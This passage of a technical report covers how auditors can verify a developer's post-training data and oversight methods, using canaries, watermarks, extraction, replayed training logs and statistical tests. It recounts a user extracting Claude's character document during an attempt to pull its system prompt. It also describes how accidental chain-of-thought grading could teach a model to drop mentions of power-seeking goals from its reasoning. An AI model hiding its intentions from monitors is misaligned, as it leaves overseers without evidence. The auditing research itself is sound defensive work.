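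1. The auditor creates 15 intermediate models by blending the base model's weights with the fine-tuned model's in steadily changing proportions. These stand in for the training checkpoints that the developer didn't release.
2. At each intermediate model, the auditor computes the gradient for every sample example, which shows how training on that example would change the weights.
3. The auditor measures how far each of these changes would move the weights toward the fine-tuned model. If the developer used a lot of medical text, medical examples should generally push in that direction.
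4. The auditor rescales the scores at each intermediate model and averages them for each kind of data, which gives a table with one row per kind and 15 columns.
5. A formula or a small neural network converts the table into estimated shares. To train the network, the auditor fine-tunes more copies of the base model on mixtures with known shares.

The WARP paper tests the method on BERT and GPT-2 Small with four public text-classification datasets. It treats each class, such as sports news, as a kind of data. For each dataset, it draws 40 random mixtures of 5,000 examples and fine-tunes both models on each mixture. It then compares the average gap between the estimated and true shares with the gap for a uniform guess, which assigns every kind the same share. If the true shares were 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, a uniform guess would be off by 10 points on average.

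| Method | BERT | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 15.4 points | 15.4 points |
| Membership inference, adding up single examples | 6.3 | 14.1 |
| WARP with the formula | 8.6 | 12.7 |
| WARP with the neural network | 4.6 | 10.4 |

The estimates for BERT are useful, but those for GPT-2 improve on the uniform guess by only about a third. On GPT-2's ten-class dataset, the average error was 6.4 points, compared with 6.9 for the uniform guess. For BERT, adding up membership scores beat WARP on two of the four datasets. Blending weights worked better than using the real intermediate checkpoints, which gave average errors of 7.4 points for BERT and 12.1 for GPT-2. The researchers suggest that real training paths are noisier than a straight line between two models.

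The experiments differ greatly from a modern post-training run. Each model made at least nine passes through 5,000 examples in a single stage. The WARP paper leaves open whether the method would work on large models trained in several stages with different objectives, and on dozens of kinds of data. The auditor also has to know the possible kinds in advance. The estimated shares always add up to 100%, so if the developer used a kind of data missing from the auditor's list, the method would spread its share over the others.

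Rival (b) in the invented case is that debate ranked only 10% of the pairs. Debate-ranked pairs and the rest would contain the same sorts of prompts and responses and differ only in their labels, and the two ranking methods would agree on most pairs. An auditor trying to estimate the share of each kind would have to rely on the few labels that differ. WARP's experiments used classes of text with different subjects or tones and did not include preference pairs.

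## Planted examples, extracted documents and forged training records

A membership test can support an accusation only if the accuser knows how often it would flag a developer who never used the data. Zhang, Das and colleagues argue that nobody can know this false positive rate for a large commercial model. They define it with a thought experiment in which a developer has collected a dataset containing a disputed text, *x*, and flips a coin to decide whether to delete *x* before training. The false positive rate is the chance that the test flags a model trained on the dataset without *x*, taken over everything that could vary between training runs. To estimate it, an auditor would have to train many such models, which outsiders can't do.

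Auditors usually count false positives on other unused texts instead. This can give a badly wrong answer even when those texts match *x* in date and topic. Suppose that models trained without *x* have a low loss on it in half of all training runs, and always have a high loss on every other unused text. An auditor who flagged low losses would report a false positive rate of zero based on the other texts, but the true rate for *x* would be 50%.

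Choosing more similar comparison texts helps only a little. Some researchers compare papers from the month before a model's training cutoff with papers from the month after, which removes most differences in date and topic. This method can't test older texts. It also fails if the developer last collected papers a year before the cutoff, because none of the tested papers would then be in the training data.

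Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to a published text and its unpublished drafts can wrongly suggest that the developer trained on the text, because other web pages repeat details from the published version. Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random from a list that included both Harry Potter and Leo Osborne. A model trained without the books would still assign a higher probability to the "Harry Potter" version, because it would have learned the name from reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles.

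### Random canaries

A data owner can avoid these problems by planting something random in the data beforehand. This is a canary, and the test for it takes three steps:

1. Before the developer collects the data, the owner draws a string at random from a large set, such as all nine-digit numbers, and places it in the data.
2. Once the model is out, the owner computes its loss on the planted string and on the other strings in the set.
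3. The owner sorts the strings by loss and flags the model if the planted one is among the *k* lowest.

If the set has *N* strings and the test is positive when the canary's loss is among the *k* lowest, the false positive rate is at most *k*/*N*. The draw has no influence on a model that did not train on the canary, so the canary is equally likely to be any of the *N* strings, and at most *k* of them can have the *k* lowest losses. The owner doesn't need to compute every loss. If the model did not train on the planted number, the chance that the number has a lower loss than 999 randomly chosen alternatives is at most 1 in 1,000.

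The proof requires no knowledge of the model or its training data, but the canary must be drawn uniformly at random, and nobody can repeat it elsewhere. A meaningless string hidden in a web page's code probably won't be repeated, since only automated crawlers are likely to read it.

Developers can filter out meaningless strings. Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, built a simple filter that flags short sequences with unusual loss and frequency. It caught random strings and repeated passages but missed their own canaries, which are documents about invented things. One set described the "Heritage Pie", a dessert from Argentina made with pheasant, okra and papaya. They drew the country and each ingredient at random from lists of plausible options, so the combinations they did not draw can be compared with the planted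 one.

They continued pretraining OLMo 7B on 100 million tokens of ordinary text plus 1,000 such documents. The model's loss on the planted facts was 5.4 standard deviations below its average loss on 1,000 alternatives. After instruction tuning, the gap was still 4.6 standard deviations. The tuned model also gave the planted answers to questions about the pie 76.5% of the time, so an auditor can look for such a canary using outputs alone. Because the canary survived instruction tuning, the auditor would also have to test the base model to find out which stage used the documents, as with copied outputs.

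### A canary test for preference data

In preference data, the label itself can be the canary. The following test is an invented illustration, set in the debate case:

1. Before training, the auditor writes 200 prompts, each with two responses of similar quality.
2. For each pair, the auditor flips a fair coin to decide which response to mark as preferred, and keeps the results secret.
3. The auditor mixes these pairs into the file of 200,000 without telling the developer which they are.
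4. After training, the auditor computes the log-ratio of both responses in each planted pair. The model leans toward the response with the higher log-ratio.
5. The auditor counts how many of the 200 leans match the coin.

If the planted labels had no effect on the weights, each lean matches its coin with a probability of exactly one half. This is true even if the model has strong preferences of its own. A model that always leans toward the longer response would still match about half the flips, because the coin ignored length. The number of matches then follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or 7.1. The chance of at least *m* matches is

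Σ C(200, *i*) / 2²⁰⁰, summed from *i* = *m* to 200

where C(200, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* pairs out of 200. For 120 matches, this chance is about 0.003. The smallest count with a chance below 1% is 117.

The test can miss the effect if training only slightly changes how the model leans. If each lean has a 60% chance of matching the planted side, a test with 200 pairs reaches the 1% threshold about 70% of the time. The table shows how many pairs the auditor would need to reach it 90% of the time.

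| Chance that a lean matches the planted side | Planted pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 320 |
| 55% | 1,300 |
| 52% | 8,100 |

The true figure could well be near the bottom of this table, since membership tests on realistic amounts of data detected almost no trace of individual DPO examples. Planting 8,100 pairs would give random labels to 4% of the file, so a developer might reasonably refuse. The log-ratio subtracts the preferences the base model already had, which could otherwise hide a small effect.

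The developer must also be unable to recognize the planted pairs, since otherwise it might train on them together with labels from another source. If the pairs were well hidden and the test succeeds, this is strong evidence that the developer trained on this file, but it does not show who produced the other labels.

### Watermarked datasets

Instead of adding examples, a data owner can lightly rewrite the whole dataset according to a secret key and later look for the key's influence in a model's outputs. In the distillation tests described earlier, the teacher's owner did much the same with the teacher's answers. In one test that Zhang, Das and colleagues cite, such marks were detectable when only 5% of the training text carried them.

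*Leave No Trace* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces TRACE, a method in which a language model paraphrases the data, favoring words to which a key gives high pseudo-random scores. To test whether a model has picked up this preference, the owner collects its answers and keeps the tokens where the choice of word was most uncertain, because the key has little influence when one word is nearly certain. The owner then checks whether their average score is above one half.

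The p-values ranged from 0.05 down to 2 × 10⁻¹⁷² across twelve combinations of model and dataset. A model fine-tuned on two marked datasets responded to each dataset's own key and not to the other's. The mark was still detectable after further training on 2.94 million unmarked examples, although the p-value rose from about 10⁻⁹⁴ to 10⁻³⁶.

The smallest of these p-values are probably too small, because they assume that an unmarked model's average score is exactly one half. With tens of thousands of tokens, even a tiny departure from one half gives an extreme result. The researchers also ran the test on twelve combinations without marked training, and none gave a false alarm. But six of the twelve p-values were 0.98 or higher, and a well-calibrated test should produce a value that high only about one time in 50. The unmarked models must have scored below one half on those keys. This error made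 false alarms less likely, but with another key it could make them more likely.

Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, avoid this assumption by relying only on the random choice of the key, as the canary test does. Their key is 250 word pairs, drawn at random from pairs of common words in the dataset. GPT-5 edits the examples so that the two words of a pair appear in the same example more often than before, changing as little else as possible. To test a model, the auditor asks it for 20,000 quiz questions and measures how strongly each pair of words is associated in them, compared with the original data. The auditor then compares the share of the 250 secret pairs that exceed a threshold with the share among all the other possible pairs.

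Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of all pairs exceed the threshold. A random key of 250 pairs would contain 5 of them on average. If 12 of the 250 secret pairs exceed it, the p-value is 0.005. The calculation holds for any model and any training history because the model's outputs stay fixed and only the key is random. Huang and colleagues checked this by testing 1,000 random keys on two unmarked models, and the false positive rate generally stayed at or below the chosen level.

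They tested the method with 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. The typical p-value was below 0.01 for each of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark. At a 5% threshold, the method detected the mark in 58 of 60 runs, while TRACE detected it in 36. They then diluted one marked benchmark with scientific abstracts. The table gives the median p-value over five keys.

| Model | Marked text 3.3% of tokens | 1.6% | 0.7% |
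|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.044 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0005 | 0.0009 | 0.014 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0004 | 0.024 | 0.048 |

With marked text at 3.3% of the tokens, p-values were below 0.01 for three of the four models. The larger models retained the mark better, which is encouraging for audits of even larger models. But each run made three passes through the data, and the largest run added only 50,000 abstracts, compared with 2.27 million SFT examples for Olmo 3 Think.

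The owner must add any watermark before releasing the data, and a developer can erase it by paraphrasing every example. The experiments used supervised fine-tuning or continued pretraining, not DPO. In DPO, marks in the preferred responses would push the model toward the key and marks in the rejected responses would push it away, so the effects might largely cancel.

### Recovering the training text

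Extraction needs no planted data. If a model produces a long, distinctive passage in response to a short prompt, it almost certainly trained on that passage or a copy of it. Zhang, Das and colleagues express this as a rough bound. If the tester tries *P* prompts, each with *U* equally likely continuations, the false positive rate is at most about *P*/*U*. For a 50-token passage in which each token could plausibly have been either of two, *U* is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, so the chance that a million prompts produce a false match is at most about one in a billion. Nobody can measure *U* exactly, so testers look for long passages with unpredictable wording and avoid prompts that give the answer away.

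Post-training data are fairly easy to extract from open models. Developers wrap each conversation in special markers that show who is speaking, and a model usually first sees these markers in post-training. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave OLMo 2 13B only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it generate text. They repeated this up to a million times and matched each result with the most similar of the 939,000 examples in the model's SFT data.

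Almost none of the results counted as memorized by the usual standard for near-copies, a string similarity of 0.9. The researchers then compared meanings instead of characters, using a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, and found at least ten times as many matches. In one case, the language model wrote a multiple-choice question asking for 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432. The training data contained the same question and explanation with different wrong options. The string similarity was only 0.699, but the similarity in meaning was 0.986. Both versions had lost their superscripts, so 6⁴ appeared as "64", and a shared error like this is better evidence of copying than a shared correct answer.

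Similarity in meaning is a looser standard than verbatim recall, and the *P*/*U* bound doesn't cover it. Two independent sources might well contain nearly the same arithmetic problem. An auditor could estimate how often this happens by running the same search on outputs from a model that never trained on the data. Barbero and colleagues also extracted prompts from a model trained by reinforcement learning. Their method doesn't directly apply to closed models, because users of those models don't control the markers.

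### The Claude character document

The best-known extraction of post-training material came from a closed model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In late 2025, Richard Weiss was trying to get the model to reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions at the start of a conversation, and it kept producing a section called "soul_overview". Willison (2025) reports in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* that Weiss regenerated the response ten times, and the only difference was one missing parenthetical remark. Weiss then had several instances of Claude reconstruct the text together, according to The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude's character*. The reconstructed text was about 14,000 tokens long and described Anthropic's mission, the order of Claude's priorities and Claude's own nature.

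The ten near-identical responses were good evidence but not conclusive, because a model repeats itself under nearly deterministic sampling whether it is recalling a text or inventing one. The length and detail of the text were stronger evidence, since an invented document would probably change in many places as the model rebuilt it. On December 2, 2025, Amanda Askell, an ethicist at Anthropic, confirmed that the text was based on a real document. She wrote that "we did train Claude on it, including in SL", meaning supervised learning, and that most extracted versions were fairly faithful.

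Anthropic published a full "constitution" for Claude on January 21, 2026 (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*). At over 35,000 tokens (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*), it is at least two and a half times as long as the extracted text, and Askell had said in December that the document was still changing. Comparing the extracted text with the published version therefore can't show how accurate the extraction was.

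Weiss's extraction showed that Anthropic had trained Claude on the text, but not how. Those details came from the company. Askell disclosed that the text was used in supervised training, and Anthropic's announcement of the constitution added that Claude uses it to generate several kinds of training data, including conversations, responses that fit its values, and rankings of possible responses. The rankings matter most to an auditor of oversight, and recitation reveals almost nothing about them. A model could recite a document that the developer included in the SFT data but never used to judge responses. It is also possible for a judge to apply a document to millions of responses without the trained model ever seeing its text.

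### Forged training records

An auditor could ask for a log of the training run, but the developer could write a false log that fits the real weights. The idea comes from research on machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of particular data after a deletion request. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) considers a developer who claims to have retrained a model without someone's data and, as proof, supplies a log of checkpoints and the batch of examples used at each step. An auditor checks a step by starting from one checkpoint, training on the listed batch and comparing the result with the next checkpoint to see whether they are close enough.

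A developer can forge a training record to hide an example by keeping all the checkpoints and replacing every batch that contained it. This works because a batch affects the weights only through its average gradient. If single gradients have variance σ², the average over *b* examples has variance σ²/*b*, so large batches from the same source give nearly the same update whichever examples they contain. Thudi and colleagues proved that, for any error tolerance above zero, almost any dataset is part of a larger one whose training record could be forged using a completely separate dataset.

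They also tried forging the training record of a small classifier of handwritten digits. For each step, they drew many random batches without the unwanted image and kept the one whose update came closest to the real one. With batches of 1,000 images, the forged checkpoints were a distance of about 10⁻⁶ from the real ones. They concluded that final weights, or even a full sequence of checkpoints, can't prove which data a developer used, so an auditor has to verify the training process itself.

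Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, replied that suitable replacements are extremely rare. They studied the set of data points whose gradient lies within ε of a given one. Under mild assumptions, the size of this set is at most proportional to

ε^((*d* − *r*)/2)

where *d* is the number of dimensions of a data point and *r* counts, roughly, the directions in which changing the data hardly affects the gradient. If *d* is 20 and *r* is 2, making the tolerance ten times stricter shrinks the bound by a factor of a billion. A random draw from ordinary data would almost never hit such a small set, so a forger would need to construct strange examples, which an auditor could detect by comparing them with normal data. Dixit and colleagues also cite earlier work that found forged batches usually produce larger errors than ordinary hardware noise does.

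The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Thudi and colleagues forged steps with ordinary images, so at a loose tolerance a forger doesn't need strange data. Dixit and colleagues show how quickly such forgery becomes impossible as the tolerance tightens. In practice, what matters is how much error the auditor must accept because of differences between machines, relative to the length of a step. Neither paper deals directly with language models in its experiments or theory. In their reply, Dixit and colleagues treat data as points in a continuous space, while text consists of separate tokens and a preference label has only two values.

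In the invented case, suppose the developer trained on a reward model's labels but also has genuine debate labels, which agree with the reward model's on 80% of the pairs. The developer wants to present the debate labels as the ones used in training. With 64 pairs per batch, only about one batch in 1.6 million would contain no pair on which the labels disagree, so the developer would have to forge almost every step. The easiest method would be to replace the disputed pairs with undisputed ones that have similar gradients. The log would then repeat some pairs and omit up to 40,000 others, which an auditor could find by counting. The developer would not need to forge anything if it lied about where the labels came from.

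### Proof of training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tried to design a log that is hard to fake. They call it a proof of training data, and it requires the developer to hand over much more than the final weights:

- the training examples, in the order the developer used them;
- the code and settings, including the random seeds;
- the checkpoints saved during training.

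The auditor repeats only a few of the segments between checkpoints, because a government that repeated every developer's whole run would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. For each segment, the auditor measures the distance between the repeated run's final weights and the reported checkpoint, then divides it by the distance the weights moved during the segment. The division is needed because an error of 10⁻⁶ could be a tiny fraction of the movement in a long segment or a large fraction in a short one.

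The auditor can check all the other segments with a test that takes less computation. Like the ancestry test based on training order, it relies on models remembering examples best just after training on them. The auditor measures how much the model's memory of each listed example improved over the segment, and does the same for examples held out of training. Suppose the model's memory improved by less than some amount for 10% of the held-out examples. If the developer trained on every listed example, far fewer than 10% of them should fall below that amount. If 3% do, the developer skipped at most about 30% of the list. The test can also reveal that a checkpoint did not come from the one before it.

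To prevent forging, Choi and colleagues require the developer to compute the random seed from the dataset. The seed fixes both the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one example changes the whole order, so the developer can't look for a batch that imitates a known update. These checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computation of the original run. The researchers don't claim that the method is provably secure, and a developer who changed only a few examples would almost certainly escape detection. The method also requires an auditor whom the developer trusts with its data and weights.

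A post-training run starts from a base model instead of random weights, so the random seed can't fix the starting point. A dishonest developer could claim to have started from a checkpoint that was already close to the finished model, and list only a short, harmless run after it. To rule this out, the developer would have to publish the base model, or at least a hash of it, before post-training begins. The training log must also include any merging of checkpoints, such as the averaging of two SFT runs for Olmo 3 Think, because training on the listed data can't reproduce that step.

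The memory test would also need a separate score for each stage, as membership tests do. In reinforcement learning, the responses don't exist until the run starts, so the developer can't compute a seed from them in advance. The log would have to contain every sampled response with its score, and the auditor would need to re-run the sampling and, where possible, the reward model or program that scored the responses. If people gave the scores, the auditor can't re-run the scoring and must rely on other evidence that those judgments took place.

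## Distinguishing a genuine oversight method from a nominal one

A verified training log can show which labels a developer trained on, but not how people arrived at those labels. In the invented debate case, the oversight could therefore be nominal, meaning that the developer reported it but it had little or no influence on the weights. The weights can reveal part of what the log leaves out, but information theory limits how much.

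### A limit on what weights can reveal

The argument has three premises:

1. The oversight method affects the weights only through the training signal, meaning the labels, scores or texts that it produces.
2. Everything else that affects the weights, such as the starting checkpoint, the settings and the random seeds, is independent of the method.
3. The auditor examines only the weights, or things that follow from them, such as outputs and log-ratios.

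Let *M* stand for the method, *S* for the signal and *W* for the finished weights. The mutual information I(*M*;*W*) is the average amount, in bits, by which seeing the weights reduces an auditor's uncertainty about the method. There are two ways to split up what the signal and the weights together reveal about the method:

I(*M*; *S*,*W*) = I(*M*;*S*) + I(*M*;*W* | *S*)

I(*M*; *S*,*W*) = I(*M*;*W*) + I(*M*;*S* | *W*)

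If the premises hold, an auditor who already had the whole signal would learn nothing more about the method from the weights, so I(*M*;*W* | *S*) is zero. Mutual information is never negative, so I(*M*;*S* | *W*) is at least zero. It follows that

I(*M*;*W*) ≤ I(*M*;*S*)

This is the data-processing inequality. It also applies to the step from weights to outputs, so an auditor who sees only outputs can learn no more than one who has the weights.

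The inequality also has a version for error rates. Let *D* be the largest difference, over all sets of possible signals, between the probability that debate produces a signal in the set and the probability that the reward model does. For any test on the weights, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate is at most *D*. If *D* is zero, every test flags honest and dishonest developers equally often.

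For rival (a), in which a cheap reward model ranked every pair, *D* is probably close to 1 because the two methods would disagree on thousands of the 200,000 pairs. The label files would be easy to tell apart, and the inequality allows a good test.

Rival (c) is different because the judges ranked the responses before the debates began, so the labels are the same as they would have been without debates. No test on the weights can therefore distinguish this developer from one that held no debates and used unaided judges. A test could still distinguish either of them from an honest developer, but only if the debates would have changed some of the judges' verdicts, since otherwise the honest developer's labels would be the same too.

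The inequality sets an upper limit, and training may lose most of the information in the signal. In Altaf's swapped-label experiment, the two sets of labels differed on half of the pairs, but the weight changes had almost the same geometry.

### How well the premises hold

Many oversight methods affect more of training than the labels. For Olmo 3 Think's preference pairs, the rule for choosing the preferred response also determined which model wrote each response. If a method is expensive, a developer may use fewer prompts, or only prompts where they expect the method to help. In some forms of debate, the assistant argues and is rewarded for winning. The assistant would then probably have some skill at debating, and training would have made debate transcripts more probable under its weights, which a reward model's labels would not do.

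The argument still holds if *S* includes every prompt, response and score that the method contributed. Including them raises the limit, which helps the auditor, but the extra evidence may not show whether the method was actually used for oversight. A developer could train an assistant on thousands of debate transcripts and still take all of its preference labels from a cheap reward model.

In reinforcement learning, the signal must also cover the whole history of the run. Each score changes the model that writes the next response, so two judges who differ slightly at the start may end up scoring quite different responses.

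Oversight can also affect the weights through staff decisions. In its April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it does not train directly against its alignment audits or its monitoring of deployed models, but does act on what they find. After seeing problems in early internal use, it added reinforcement learning tasks that penalize privilege escalation and destructive workarounds. An auditor who looked only for the monitors' scores in the training data would miss this influence.

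A developer could ask a debate panel to choose the best of 16 checkpoints. That choice carries at most four bits of information (log₂ 16 = 4). It might matter a great deal to users, but an auditor would find almost no evidence of it in the weights, because the developer could have produced the same checkpoint without the panel.

The independence premise fails if a developer's circumstances affect both the method and the rest of the training. Companies that can afford 200,000 debates may also have better pretraining data or prefer certain learning rates. A classifier trained on released models could then correctly predict the method from the learning rate, but that would not show that the debates affected the model. Retraining from the same checkpoint with only the labels changed removes this problem.

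The premise that the auditor sees only the weights is the easiest to drop. The limit doesn't apply to an auditor who can inspect the labels or debate transcripts, or watch the judges work.

### A test on pairs where the judges disagree

The argument suggests a test for auditors who do have to rely on the weights. The test is a proposal, no published study seems to have tried it, and all of its figures are invented. It uses only the pairs on which debate and the suspected reward model pick different winners, since the two accounts predict the same label for every other pair:

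1. The auditor collects pairs of responses like those in the developer's dataset.
2. The auditor obtains a debate verdict and the reward model's choice for each pair, and keeps the pairs on which they differ.
3. For each remaining pair, the auditor computes both responses' log-ratios between the finished assistant and the checkpoint from just before DPO. As with canaries in preference data, this removes the preferences that the model already had.
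4. The auditor counts how often the response with the higher log-ratio is the one that won the debate.

If *p* is the share of the *n* pairs on which the model sides with debate, and 50% is the value for a model that favors neither side, the result lies

*z* = 2(*p* − 0.5)√*n*

standard errors from 50%. The reward model imagined so far disagreed with the debate judges on 20% of pairs. A better one would be harder to catch, so suppose that it disagrees on only 5%, which gives 10,000 of the 200,000 pairs. If the assistant sides with debate on 52% of them, *z* is 2 × 0.02 × 100 = 4, a result that chance would produce about once in 30,000 tries.

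The test is much weaker if debate ranked only a tenth of the pairs. If the effect shrinks in proportion and the other labels favor neither side on these pairs, the assistant sides with debate on 50.2% of them and *z* is only 0.4. Reaching a *z* of 4 would take about a million pairs on which the judges disagree. At a 5% disagreement rate, the auditor would have to run 20 million debates to find them, 100 times as many as the developer claims to have held.

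Under rival (b), however, the reward model ranked the other nine tenths, so those labels have the opposite effect. The table assumes that a reward model's labels are as strong as debate labels and that the effects are additive.

| Source of the labels | Share siding with debate | *z* with 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Debate for every pair | 52% | 4 |
| Debate for a tenth, a neutral source for the rest | 50.2% | 0.4 |
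| Rival (b): debate for a tenth, the reward model for the rest | 48.4% | −3.2 |
| Rival (a): the reward model for every pair | 48% | −4 |

The auditor could thus distinguish rival (b) from an honest developer almost as easily as it could rival (a). Distinguishing the two rivals from each other is harder because their predictions differ by only 0.4 points, and the auditor would need 250,000 pairs for that difference to equal four standard errors.

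The auditor shouldn't expect a model that never learned from debate to side with debate on 50% of the disputed pairs. The reward model's labels match the debate labels on 95% of pairs. If its mistakes are scattered, an assistant trained on its labels may learn the general pattern without the mistakes and side with debate on many of the disputed pairs. An assistant trained on genuine debate labels may also side with the reward model. If the reward model tends to favor long answers, that assistant may pick up a weaker version of the same habit, since long answers also win most debates in this example.

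The auditor therefore needs the retrained control models described earlier to find out what share each account predicts. The auditor could also use them to test the assumption that effects shrink in proportion, which may be wrong for DPO. A small set of debate labels might have almost no effect if most other labels contradict them, or a strong one if they all concern the same subject.

### What the auditor must have

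The auditor needs four things for this test, and most outsiders have at most the first:

- The weights of the assistant and of the checkpoint from just before DPO.
- The suspected reward model. An outsider may have to guess which one the developer would have used, and a different reward model would disagree with debate on different pairs.
- Debate verdicts that don't depend on the developer's word. If the developer passed off the reward model's choices as debate verdicts, its own file would contain no disagreements at all. The auditor has to run new debates with similar judges, debaters and rules.
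- Enough computing power for the control models.

The auditor could save money by holding debates only on pairs that are difficult for the reward model, where disagreement is probably more common. This is sound as long as the auditor chooses the pairs before looking at the assistant's log-ratios. Olmo 3 would be a good subject for a first trial because its data and checkpoints are public. A researcher could relabel the pairs with two judges, train a model on each judge's labels, and see whether the test identifies the right judge for each model.

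### Evidence against each rival

The disagreement test is more precise against rival (a) than the reward that Beigi and colleagues' method recovers, because that reward would be wrong on more pairs than the 5% on which the two judges differ.

Rivals (a) and (b) are much easier to test if the developer hands over the label file. The auditor runs the suspected reward model on 1,000 random pairs from the file and counts the labels the model doesn't reproduce. With honest debate labels and 5% disagreement, the auditor should expect about 50 mismatches, compared with about 5 under rival (b) and none under rival (a). With the weights alone, separating the two rivals took 250,000 disputed pairs.

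The file is useful only if the developer trained on it. Work on verified training tries to check this, mostly for customers who pay a provider to fine-tune a model. *OVIG* (2026), which checks training through gradients, is based on the premise that a model's final behavior, including watermarks and other signs that the provider used certain data, can't by itself establish that the provider followed the declared process. *ReplayAudit* (2026) repeats selected intervals of a run from sealed records, and its tests included Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion parameters. For each interval, the auditor needs the checkpoints, training state and batches, so the developer has to disclose private weights and data. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, combine quick checks of a model's behavior with occasional replays. They tested runs with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Their method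 can show that given data were absent from a run as well as present, so an auditor could use it to check that the developer didn't train on the reward model's labels.

None of this work covers how the training data was produced. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) defines the task formally. Given a trusted hash of the starting model, a dataset and the training settings, the customer verifies that these produced the claimed checkpoint. This definition takes the dataset and its labels as given.

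For rival (b), the auditor can also ask to see the debates. If the developer commits to a hash of every transcript before training, the auditor can later request 20 at random. A developer that held debates for only 10% of the pairs would have a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of having all 20. Without the early commitment, it could hold the missing debates after receiving the request. Some would probably end in a verdict that contradicts the label, but the developer could repeat a debate until the verdict matched.

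Rival (c) would pass all of these checks. The transcripts are real, the reward model fails to reproduce the labels, and a replay confirms that the developer trained on them. The auditor has to test whether the debates influenced the labels, and can do so with the same idea of looking only at disagreements:

1. The auditor recruits new judges and has some rank a sample of the pairs without help and others rank the same pairs after reading the debates.
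2. The auditor keeps the pairs on which the two groups reach different verdicts.
3. The auditor counts how often the developer's label matches the verdict of the judges who read the debate.

Suppose that the labels match on 70% of these pairs if the original judges followed the debates and on 30% if they ranked the responses beforehand. With 100 such pairs, an honest developer's result would be expected to be four standard errors above 50%. Getting equally strong evidence from the weights took 10,000 pairs in the earlier example, because the weights retain only weak evidence of each label. Individual judges are inconsistent, so the auditor should compare the majority verdicts of several judges per group. Otherwise many of the differences between groups would come from that inconsistency instead of the debates.

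An auditor who is involved before labeling begins can run a stronger test. The auditor writes 50 pairs in which the better response depends on a fact that the auditor decides by coin flip and tells only to the debaters. Judges who rank these pairs before the debate can be right only half the time on average. If judges are right on 80% of them after the debate, the result is about 4.2 standard errors above chance. Together with a canary or a replay linking the labels to the weights, this would be good evidence that debate affected the model.

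Hardware might one day provide part of this evidence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) discusses devices that would keep verifiable records of training. In principle, such records could show that a developer trained a model to follow a particular constitution. How to do this in practice, particularly without exposing private information, remains an open problem. Rival (c) would also remain a problem, since the judges make their decisions away from the hardware.

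### Chains of thought graded by accident

OpenAI and Anthropic have both discovered an unintended signal in their training that judged the model's chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes before its answer. If a grader marks the model down for worrying passages in this reasoning, the model may learn to leave them out without behaving any better, and people who read the reasoning to catch misbehavior would lose evidence. Unlike the debate case, where a reported signal may be missing, these cases involve an unreported signal that was present, so they show how well a developer with full access can trace a weak signal.

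The main outside assessment of OpenAI's case is *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk and received an early draft of OpenAI's findings. The affected grader, a language model that scores transcripts, was used on about 1.5% of the trajectories (complete attempts at a task) in GPT-5.4 Thinking's reinforcement learning. OpenAI found the problem from training records rather than from the finished models, by building a system that automatically detects when a grader is exposed to the chain of thought and running it on past training runs.

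To look for effects, OpenAI then compared scores from graders that could see the reasoning with scores from graders that could not, and found no easily measured difference. It also tracked a monitorability score, which measures how useful a model's reasoning is to someone watching for misbehavior. This score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training without the error for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

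The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI that a substantial effect was unlikely, and wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the news had raised. But the reviewer also described a harmful effect that both checks could miss. If the model mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowered the reward only in those cases, the model would learn not to mention such goals. Its other reasoning would stay the same, and so would the monitorability score. By the reviewer's two figures, this would involve only 15 trajectories per million, though the review gives a number ten times as high, apparently by mistake.

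A model trained not to make stray remarks might still reveal its intentions when it needed to reason through a harmful action, but there would be less evidence that it had bad goals at all. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, makes a related distinction between a model's propensity to write down its reasoning and its need to do so for a hard task, and notes that existing evaluations don't separate the two. Discouraging stray remarks would change the propensity, and a score based mainly on reasoning that the model needs could miss that change.

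The comparison of graders was also too noisy to detect a small effect. OpenAI's baseline was the disagreement between two graders that could not see the reasoning and had slightly different prompts. The reviewer thought such graders might disagree 3% of the time, in which case the comparison could not rule out a 1% effect from seeing the reasoning. If the whole run involved ten trillion tokens, as the reviewer guessed it might have, up to 1% × 1.5% of it, or 1.5 billion tokens, could have carried the unwanted signal. That may be more than the amount of training in most research on how quickly reinforcement learning damages monitorability.

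OpenAI ran its own experiments on this question, and all but one used more affected samples than any of the released models. The experiments did not noticeably change the properties of reasoning that OpenAI measured, such as how confident it sounds. The reviewer found this convincing for those properties but doubted that the result also holds for rare mentions of bad goals, which training might suppress at a different speed.

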